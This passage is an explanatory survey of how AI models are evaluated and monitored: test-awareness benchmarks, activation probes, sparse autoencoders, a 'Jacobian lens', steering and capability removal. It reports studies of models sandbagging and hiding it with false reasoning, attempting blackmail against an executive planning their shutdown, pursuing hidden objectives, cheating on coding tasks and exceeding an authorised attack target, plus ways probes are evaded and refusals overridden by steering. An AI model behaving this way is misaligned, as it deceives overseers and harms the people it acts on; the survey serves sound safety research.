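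The answers were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best of nine leading models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies scored higher than that company's older ones. But the scores depended on which questions were asked. Needham and colleagues had chosen five questions that worked well for one OpenAI model and put them to every model. Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately, and found that a fixed set could understate a model's awareness by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between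 the highest and lowest of the 12 models.

In one experiment, every model also rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models. The writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations, though it should have explained none.

A model may not have a single belief about whether a conversation is a test. On one set of programming tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the conversations, but usually did when asked where the same conversations came from. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can consist of genuine programming problems.

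These scores measure a capability, because the researchers asked the models directly. They don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether it then behaves differently. The chain of thought provides some evidence on this. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in some tests. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the testing document released with the model, which reports that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

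This tendency is itself emergent, because developers do not have to train for it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it increased in OpenAI's o3 and newer models during reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities. Counting remarks in the chain of thought probably underestimates how often models recognise tests, because a model may do so without writing it down.

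Several groups have edited the activations associated with recognising a test to find out whether recognition changes a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments on open models and Anthropic's work on its own models, in which weakening or strengthening these activations changed safety-relevant behaviour. This suggests that some safety results depend partly on whether the model recognises the test. A supervisor couldn't use these findings to correct a score, however, because editing activations may have other effects too.

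Another weakness of asking a model about tests is that the question itself may make a transcript seem more like a test. This doesn't affect AUROC if it raises all the ratings equally, but it can if it raises some more than others. Li and colleagues see this as the strongest argument for also measuring activations, which outsiders can't do on models whose weights are secret.

### Testing closer to real use

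One way to improve tests is to make them more realistic. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, proposes simulating the conversations that a new model will have after release. This covers a wider range of uses than a fixed list of test questions, and it can reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. It also estimates how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. The developer can compare that estimate with what happens after release, a direct check on accuracy that few other tests offer.

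Fully realistic tests are still hard to build. One method takes a real conversation with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. Li and colleagues replaced between one and nine of the last messages this way. Even with nine replaced, the ratings depended about as strongly as before on which model had written the original conversation.

Developers can also build tests around actual incidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, OpenAI designed a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A difference this large is convincing evidence that behaviour on this test changed. The zero is less informative on its own, because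 if it came from 300 runs, for example, the true rate under the same conditions could still be almost 1%, and the rate in a different situation could be higher.

The same arithmetic limits simulated deployment. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one conversation in a million, a developer would need about three million simulated conversations with no misbehavior, and a reliable way to detect it. According to the paper, traditional stress tests are still essential for rare events.

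Simulated deployment is therefore better for measuring propensities than dangerous capabilities. Ordinary users rarely ask a model to break into a bank, so even a perfect imitation of their conversations would reveal little about whether the model could do it. To find out, a supervisor has to bring the skill out deliberately or look for signs of it in the model's activations.

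## Reading capabilities from a model's internal activity

A company that runs a language model can read its activations on every request with very little extra processing, because the model computes them anyway. The activations may also contain information that the model leaves out of its text. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), earlier researchers found that leading models could hide deliberate underperformance from a monitor in 16% to 36% of cases by writing false reasoning in their chain of thought.

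But activations come from one run on one input. They can show what the model is representing at that moment, such as that a request looks like an attack, and sometimes what it is inclined to do next. They may contain no sign of a skill that only other inputs bring out, such as writing the attack code that the ten-token phrase triggers. Most of the methods researchers have tried therefore measure something other than capability, though a supervisor may still want that information.

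### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from activations. To build one that detects requests for help with cyberattacks, researchers collect a few thousand requests and label each one as an attack or as harmless. They run the model on every request and save the activations at one layer, often near the middle. An algorithm then searches for a list of weights w and an offset b that make

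score = σ(w·x + b)

close to 1 for the attacks and close to 0 for the rest. Here x is the list of activations and σ is the S-shaped curve from psychometrics. Finally, the researchers choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.

Suppose the layer has only three activations and training produces w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. For a request with activations (1.5, 0.2, 0.4), the sum is 3 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the probe raises an alarm. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the probe still needs very little computation compared with running the model.

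A high score means that the activations resemble those of the labelled attacks, but the probe may have learned to recognise something else that accompanied the attacks in the training examples. Researchers can check this by changing the situation and seeing whether the score changes accordingly. This check is enough for a probe that only has to raise an alarm. To find out whether the model itself uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

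### When most alarms are false

Suppose a company handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are attacks. Its probe catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless exchanges:

- true alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, because attacks are so rare that even a small error rate on everything else produces far more false alarms than real ones. The probe is still informative, since an alarm raises the estimated probability of an attack almost a hundredfold.

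The company can send the alarms to a slower check that takes more computation, such as a second language model that reads the whole exchange. If this check confirms 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 86 real and 100 false alarms remain. Nearly half of the alarms that reach a person are now real, and the second check has run on only 1% of exchanges. However, about 14 attacks get through instead of 5.

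The second check works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions. If all 9,999 false alarms were harmless cybersecurity questions, a check with a 14% error rate would leave 1,400 of them, and only about 6% of the remaining alarms would be real.

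### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues wanted a cheap way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since used their findings in probes for its public Gemini products. Their main difficulty was that users can submit up to a million tokens, but they trained mostly on short prompts because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much.

A simple linear probe scores each token, averages the scores, and raises an alarm if the average is above zero. Suppose an attack contains 50 tokens that score 5, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 0.5, so the probe raises an alarm. If someone hides the same 50 tokens in 900,000 tokens of software code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the attack.

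The researchers' preferred probe averages scores over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and keeps the highest average, which in this example would be 5 in both prompts. But a longer prompt is more likely to get a high score by accident. One probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens caught all the long attacks but wrongly flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

These are the error rates of the simple probe, the preferred probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the researchers asked it to judge the prompts:

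| Error | Simple probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
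| Missed attacks, rewritten as part of a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The preferred probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model and does about as well on several tests. However, it misses between 3% and 42% of attacks, depending on their form, so a supervisor can't rely on a single error rate. An attacker can choose the form the probe misses most often, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

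The threshold is partly a matter of judgement too. The researchers counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. They also tested a combination in which the probe classified the prompts it scored very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the rest, about 8% of the total. The combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, but the uncertainty ranges were wide.

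The probe was checked against labels that describe the request, which is suitable for an alarm. But a model that recognised an attack and was very bad at hacking could produce just as high a score, so the probe does not measure how dangerous the model's answer would be.

### Probing for deception

Linear probes have also been trained to detect when a model is deceiving people, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research in 2025. Taylor and colleagues report that such probes can work surprisingly well outside the simple examples used to train them. The auditors in their sandbagging game used a similar method. They told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement, and trained a probe to tell the two sets of activations apart.

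The probe worked on Cedar, the password-locked model, which underperformed on many tasks. On many tests, it gave Cedar clearly higher deception scores than it gave an innocent reference model. When the researchers supplied the password after the game, Cedar's scores fell. The difference remained after they accounted for whether Cedar had answered correctly, so the probe was not simply detecting wrong answers. The exception was noughts and crosses, where Cedar's deception scores tended to be higher when it played well.

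The probe was less reliable on the other models. Baobab and Oak had learned to overuse double negatives and repeat the answer options, and both habits raised their probe scores. The auditors could see the cause but had no clean way to correct for it. Oak's scores also did not rise when it was actually holding back. Maple, which was innocent, looked deceptive when compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when compared with a larger, more varied set. The auditors ultimately gave the probe little weight, even though it was right about Cedar.

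The password experiment is good evidence that the score followed Cedar's underperformance. It doesn't show that Cedar used what the probe measured to decide when to underperform, because testing that would require changing the activations. The result also may not hold for other models. Niyigaba and colleagues cite 2026 research by Natarajan and others, who found that the success of such probes varies by model and that they generalise poorly between types of deception. Even from a reliable deception score, a supervisor would learn only that a model might be hiding a skill, and would still have to bring the skill out to learn how strong it is.

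### Splitting activations into features

Researchers can train a probe only for a property that they have already thought of. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so they might reveal properties that nobody was looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum:

x ≈ f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + fₙ·dₙ

Each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, called a feature, and each f is a number that measures how active that feature is. There can be more than 100,000 features, but training penalises the autoencoder for every f that isn't zero, so only a small share are active for any token. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it stands for. One feature might respond to question marks and another to French.

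If the features matched the concepts a model uses, a supervisor could in principle list everything the model represents. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a model with 9 billion weights. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including some with new tricks for getting around a model's refusals.

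An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC above 0.999 on the new examples. Probes that used a single feature could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also lost relevant information, since a linear probe on its rebuilt activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new examples than one on the originals.

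The features did help the researchers find a fault in their data. A feature for question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. Without this discovery, the linear probe might have relied on question marks and still seemed accurate. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that they could detect such faults about as well using simple methods without an autoencoder. The DeepMind team moved most of its effort elsewhere and suggested that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders.

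### What the negative results mean for interpretability

Interpretability is the attempt to understand how a model works by examining its internals. Its most ambitious version, which some researchers call enumerative safety, aims for a complete and accurate account of what a model computes. A supervisor could check such an account for dangerous skills.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that DeepMind's experiment was a poor test of sparse autoencoders. He would not expect even a perfect list of features to do much better than a linear probe when good labels are available. He also thinks a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, so its success suggests that interpretability in general is less necessary than people thought.

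Marks expects internal measurements to help most where labels can't separate two explanations of a model's behaviour. For example, one model might tell people what it calculates to be true, while another tells them what they will believe. The two models give the same answers whenever people know the truth, so questions with known answers can't distinguish them, but an internal measurement might. He and his colleagues had used features to stop a classifier from relying on gender without any data that isolated gender. He accepts, though, that deleting gendered words also works well in that case, which makes the result less impressive.

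Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise much in practice, since people could put the same effort into creating better data. A member of the DeepMind team added that one experiment alone had not changed their mind. Several other attempts had also failed, and the few successes seemed rather contrived. They argued that if sparse autoencoders were so good, it should not have been this hard to find a use for them.

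Marks replied that anyone who had counted on an exhaustive account probably had to change their mind, but that he had never expected one. He thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already. That position is reasonable for someone who wants ideas about what to test, but it is less help to a supervisor who wants to declare a model safe, because a list of features that might be incomplete can't rule out a dangerous skill.

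### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, introduced a different way of reading activations, called the Jacobian lens. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to an activation would change the model's tendency to produce each word, either immediately or later in the text, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. Averaging picks out effects that hold in general rather than in one particular sentence. This gives each token in the vocabulary a direction, and for any activation the method lists the words that the activation most strongly promotes. A Jacobian is the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

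For example, they gave models the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the sentence nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the activations with the "ant" part, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

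This is much better evidence than a match with labels, because it shows that the models use what the lens measures. A further experiment split the representation of each intermediate concept into the part along the lens's directions and the remainder. The lens's part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation in the representation, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering through the lens's directions.

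Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to the "global workspace" that, in a theory from neuroscience, makes a small amount of information available to many parts of the brain at once. It contrasts deliberately planning where to shop with adjusting one's posture without noticing. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. Others can try the method on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one.

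The lens misses some of the information a model uses. A model has to track line length to continue a text whose lines are all about the same width. In one test, the model broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing the lens's directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. The researchers warn that a model might also carry out a well-practised form of misbehaviour without the lens showing it.

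### Removing the recognition of a test

The lens also helped to explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs of a safety test. In the test, the model manages a company's email and discovers that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. While the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

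The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to tests, such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark". After this change, the model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). Part of its good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, but it still refused on ethical grounds in most of these runs.

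The 7% rate is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would resort to blackmail in real use, because the scenario is artificial and the edit may have had side effects. But the intervention revealed behaviour that had not appeared in 180 ordinary runs, and the researchers used the lens to choose that intervention.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective to test whether auditors could discover it. They taught the model about supposed biases in the reward models used in its training, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and trained it to satisfy these biases while concealing that it was doing so. Teams with different levels of access then tried to discover the objective. Sparse autoencoders had seemed well suited to this search. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds passages by their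 meaning, was a good alternative for searching the training data, though outside auditors may not have that data.

The Anthropic researchers later applied the Jacobian lens to this model. "Reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the lens's 25 strongest words at the start of the model's answers, even to questions like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a similar model without the hidden objective. An older version of the lens, which reads middle layers as if they were the last one, found neither word at the same positions.

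The result is impressive, but these researchers knew the objective and could choose the two words to match it. An auditor who didn't know the objective would see 25 words at every layer and position and would have to notice the odd ones. The comparison between the two models also doesn't show that these representations cause the chocolate recipes. To test that, someone would have to remove the representations and ask for a recipe.

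The researchers found a similar sign in a model that others had trained to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens on ordinary programming requests. They appeared once the model had trained on documents about cheating, before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. This could serve as an early warning. But training on such documents might make these words more likely to appear even in a model that never went on to cheat, so the supervisor would need to know how often the warning is false.

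### Skills that a model is not using

In both models, the lens detected a disposition. Researchers have done much less work on detecting a skill that a model has but isn't using. *Structured but Silent* (2026) comes close, since it examines whether activations encode the particular capabilities a request requires. But a model could represent what a task requires without being able to do it, just as someone can recognise that a letter is in Japanese without being able to read it.

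Another approach is to add random noise to a model's weights. If a model is holding back, the mechanism that lowers its performance may be more fragile than the skill itself, so a little noise may raise its score. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Tice and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can reveal hidden capabilities. A large rise would be good evidence of a hidden skill, because random noise is unlikely to create one, but the lack of a rise is only weak evidence that nothing is hidden. Noise recovered almost nothing in Niyigaba and colleagues' comparison. Taylor and colleagues concluded after their game that a version of the method might have approached the results of fine-tuning, but only with great effort and some false alarms.

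In their own method, Niyigaba and colleagues used internal measurements to choose which attention heads to adjust, but they inferred that a model had the skill from its higher score after the adjustment.

Interventions can also show which internal processes a skill depends on. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers suppressed the ten most active lens directions at each token across a band of layers. The strongest suppression reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but barely changed its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Suppression hurt its performance on mathematical word problems much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. A supervisor who disabled the internal process might therefore find that the model could still solve the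 problems by writing out the steps.

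## Steering a model and removing a capability

Kalman's controllability test requires equations that nobody has for a language model's skills. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026, mostly at Apple) introduces a substitute that requires only samples of a model's output.

### Testing for control by sampling

Cheng and colleagues treat a conversation as the system. It starts with an opening text, takes the user's messages as inputs, and outputs a score for the model's latest reply, such as its length. The reachable set contains every score that some series of messages can produce from a given opening. The controllable set contains the scores reachable from every opening, though their experiments required only 90% of openings.

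Nobody can try every message, so they draw messages at random and record which scores turn up. For a continuous score, they divide the scale into bands and treat each band as one outcome. To be confident, with probability 1 − δ, of having seen every outcome that has a probability of at least p, they need m samples, where

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

and N is the number of possible outcomes. The second term comes from the chance of missing something. All m samples miss an outcome of probability p with a chance of (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing at least one of N such outcomes is at most N·(1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the term.

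Cheng and colleagues suggest keeping N small, for example by sorting replies only into safe and unsafe, so that N = 2. With δ = 0.05, a supervisor who ignores outcomes rarer than 1% needs about 370 samples. Lowering that cut-off to 1 in 10,000 raises the number to about 37,000. If every sampled reply is safe, the supervisor can be 95% confident that unsafe replies are rarer than the cut-off.

That covers only one opening. A second formula gives the number of openings to test, which is 57 for a 90% standard and error settings of 5%. But all 57 estimates have to be right at once, and 95% confidence in each guarantees only about a 5% chance of this. If the supervisor raises the confidence for each opening to 99.9%, the 1% cut-off requires about 760 samples per opening, or about 43,000 conversations in total.

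The result also depends on which messages the supervisor samples. An attacker doesn't pick messages at random, and random sampling would almost never produce the ten-token phrase that unlocks hidden attack code. Cheng and colleagues say their guarantees don't transfer to a new selection of messages or openings, or to a new way of scoring replies. A supervisor who has seen 37,000 safe replies to ordinary requests therefore has no guarantee about requests designed to get around the model's refusals.

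### How controllable small models are

In the main experiment, the researchers asked three models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, to write a text with a particular formality on a scale from 0 to 1. Another program scored the result. When a model missed the target, the researchers told it whether its text was too formal or too informal and gave it the requested and actual scores.

Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all tended to be too formal. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The scores also overshot the target instead of settling on it. The models received the score of each reply before writing the next one, so the overshooting was probably not caused by delay, as it was in the earlier example of a supervisor with old readings.

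Qwen3-4B followed the requests most closely, with a median error of 0.09. The transcripts suggest that it picked the example closest to the requested formality and changed a few words. When the researchers asked for a formality of about 26%, it started from "Wow I'm so tired", which they had labelled as 25% formal. Much of the control therefore came from the scale of labelled examples the researchers supplied.

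Larger models were easier to control. But without examples, even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while random texts would have missed it by 0.33.

A system can also be controllable in the formal sense without doing what the user asks, because an outcome counts as reachable if some input leads to it, even if nobody knows which one. For example, two image generators produced images across the full range of colour saturation, but the saturation had almost no relation to the request, with a correlation below 0.1. A supervisor has to know which input to use, so Cheng and colleagues also measured how closely outputs followed requests.

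When a capability is dangerous, the supervisor wants the unsafe outcome to be unreachable. Greater controllability may then be a disadvantage, because it helps anyone who can send the model messages, including an attacker.

### Adding a direction to the activations

A supervisor can also act on a model's activations or weights, which Nosrati and colleagues list alongside prompts as ways of applying control theory to language models. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer while the model runs. The most common way to find the vector is to run the model on texts with some property and texts without it, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. (Researchers call vectors for character traits persona vectors.) The intervention is then

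h′ = h + α·v

where h is the original list of activations, v the steering vector and α the strength.

Suppose a layer has three activations. They average (2, 1, 0) on cheerful texts and (0, 1, 1) on other texts, so v is (2, 0, −1). If the activations for a new request are (1, 3, 2), steering with α = 0.5 changes them to (2, 3, 1.5). A negative α would make the output less cheerful.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that, in a simplified model, the chance of the wanted concept appearing follows an S-shaped curve as the steering strength α grows, and that steering always worsens the model's overall prediction of text. Near zero, the added loss grows with α², so doubling a small α roughly quadruples it. This is because the proof assumes a perfectly trained model, whose loss is at a minimum. Any change raises the loss, but the curve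 is flat at the minimum, so a small change raises it very little.

At very high strengths, the steering vector overwhelms everything else in the activations, and the output stops depending on the prompt. A model steered strongly enough towards joy will favour words like "happiness" whatever the question.

The researchers tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including joy, lying and evil. The loss behaved as predicted in all the models. The S-shaped curve mostly appeared too, but in some cases strong steering made the models produce punctuation instead of words related to the concept. The best strength also varied with the prompt, so a supervisor who uses the same α for every conversation will steer some too much and others too little.

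### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with simpler methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, using the versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights. The goal was to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. Another model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores zero.

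Wu and colleagues also tested how well the methods could detect a concept in a text, measured by AUROC:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Vector trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
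| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered the models best. Its lead was larger on the 9-billion-parameter model, where prompting scored about 1.07. With every steering method, the models followed requests less well as steering strength increased.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A supervisor who can detect a property accurately therefore can't assume that steering the model along the direction used to detect it will change that property.

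Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly dispute the result for sparse autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched features to topics using the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output. Steering with the remaining features worked almost as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. They kept at most the 50 best matches, so the result does not show that a useful feature exists for every topic a supervisor might care about. They also suggest that the comparison with prompting may be unfair to steering, because developers train these models to follow prompts.

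A user can write a prompt that contradicts the supervisor's prompt but can't remove a steering vector that way, and *AxBench* does not measure this weakness of prompting. The benchmark tests whether a method can add a topic, which is a change in propensity, but not whether a method can remove a skill.

### Steering with feedback

Ordinary steering applies the same push regardless of the result. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) compare it to a proportional controller, which corrects in proportion to the error. Such a controller usually leaves some error. Suppose a room loses 1 degree a minute, and a heater adds half a degree a minute for every degree the room is below its target. Once the room is 2 degrees too cold, the heater replaces heat as fast as the room loses it, so the temperature stays 2 degrees below the target.

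Engineers solve this with an integral term, which adds up past errors and so keeps growing until the error is gone. It tends to overshoot, because the accumulated correction is still there when the room reaches its target. A derivative term reduces the overshoot by weakening the correction when the error is shrinking quickly. Nguyen and colleagues use all three terms to compute the steering vector for each layer k:

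u(k) = Kp·r(k) + Ki·(r(0) + … + r(k − 1)) + Kd·(r(k) − r(k − 1))

Here r(k) is the difference between the average activations for wanted and unwanted texts at that layer, and each of the three Ks sets the strength of one term.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 prompts from a collection designed to draw out toxic language. According to one classifier, the share of toxic continuations from Meta's Llama 3 8B fell from 5.8% to 0.7%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than one point. The best method without the two extra terms reduced toxicity to 1.2%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary steering. The difference between 0.7% and 1.2% is within the reported uncertainty, although two language models that judged the same outputs also rated the new method better.

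The three judges' results differed much more on the level of toxicity. After steering, the classifier labeled 0.7% of outputs toxic, while the two language models labeled 4.4% and 4.9% toxic. A supervisor with a limit of 2% would approve the model if they used the classifier and reject it if they used either language model.

The feedback controller treats each of the model's layers as a step, and the errors it corrects are averages that the researchers computed in advance from training examples. Despite its name, it does not respond to what the model writes, so it applies the same correction even when a conversation is unlike those examples.

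*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a way to steer models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The controller continually measures a quantity such as height, compares it with the target and adjusts the strength of steering based on the difference. Steering at a constant strength often made the robots worse at their tasks. The method needs a quantity that an instrument can measure continuously, so it would be hard to apply to skill at finding software flaws, which is not as easy to measure as height.

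### Hiding a skill or removing it

All the interventions so far change what a model tends to do. A steering vector doesn't change the weights, so the model returns to its earlier behaviour when someone turns the vector off. Anyone with access to the weights can also steer the model in the opposite direction. Nguyen and colleagues used their method to override the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B. The model then complied with about 95% of the harmful requests they tested, and its scores on general tests fell by a few points at most.

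It is harder to tell whether a skill is gone, because a model can relearn it with enough training. The fairest comparison is with a model that never learned the skill. The developers have removed the skill if the treated model needs as much training to regain it as the other model needs to learn it, but have mostly hidden it if the treated model needs far less.

Developers use unlearning to try to erase knowledge from a finished model, usually by fine-tuning it. In one version, called circuit breaking, they disrupt the model's activations on harmful texts but preserve them on harmless ones. Such methods can greatly lower scores on the target subject with little damage to the model's other abilities. But *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that other researchers have recovered the suppressed knowledge by fine-tuning on the subject, using jailbreaks and rephrasing the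 question. Sometimes the knowledge came back after harmless fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

This fits an explanation that Jain and colleagues proposed in 2023. They found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, which further training can quickly remove. The password-locked models that regained their skills after training on a single correct answer also fit this explanation.

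### Keeping dangerous material out of training

Developers can avoid the problem by leaving the subject out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch with and without texts on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers searched every document for words on a blocklist. About 8% of the pretraining documents contained at least two of these words, and the strictest version of the filter removed them all. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

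The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the subject, while fine-tuning can consistently undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or they found it with a search tool. Circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. The evidence also comes from models that would have had little dangerous knowledge even without filtering. The unfiltered model answered only about half of the multiple-choice questions correctly, when guessing would have got a quarter right.

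Filtering also removes useful material. Shilov and colleagues note that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of the dangerous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are dangerous. A less strict filter would keep more harmless documents but also let more dangerous ones through.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

Shilov and colleagues' own method tolerates such errors better. They reserve a small part of the network for the dangerous subject and then train in three ways, depending on the label of the text:

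1. Text with a dangerous label changes only the reserved weights.
2. For text with a harmless label, they set the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
3. Text without a clear label can change any of the weights.

After training, the reserved weights are permanently set to zero. The method works even when the labels miss some dangerous texts, because these texts still mostly change the reserved weights. Those weights already handle the subject, so training tends to strengthen them further.

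The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For any given level of general knowledge, their method left the model worse at biology than either filter did. For a given loss of biology knowledge, it also preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The method needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge.

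They then fine-tuned each model on biology until it predicted biology texts as well as an untreated model, and compared the results with RMU, a leading unlearning method:

| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Reserved weights | 92 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |

The model with reserved weights was trained on the biology articles, yet it relearned the subject as slowly as the model that was never trained on them, which is good evidence that the knowledge was removed. The unlearned model recovered about seven times faster, so much of its knowledge must have survived.

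These models are tiny by current standards. In separate tests on models with 8 to 64 million weights, less of the subject leaked into the rest of the network in the larger models. That is encouraging, but the largest of them is still thousands of times smaller than a leading model. The Wikipedia experiment also measured how well a model predicts biology texts, not whether it can do anything dangerous with biology.

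There is therefore evidence that filtering and reserved weights remove a capability, but not that prompting, steering or the unlearning methods tested so far do. Both successful methods require knowing which texts a model learns the capability from. That is feasible for a body of facts, which tends to be concentrated in certain documents. It would be much harder for a skill like finding software flaws, because a model may learn it from the same code it learns to program from.

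Both methods also require developers to name the capability before pretraining starts. If they discover an unplanned skill when testing the finished model, they can suppress it immediately, but to remove it by either method they would have to retrain the model from scratch.

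## Emergent misalignment, a trait detected and reversed

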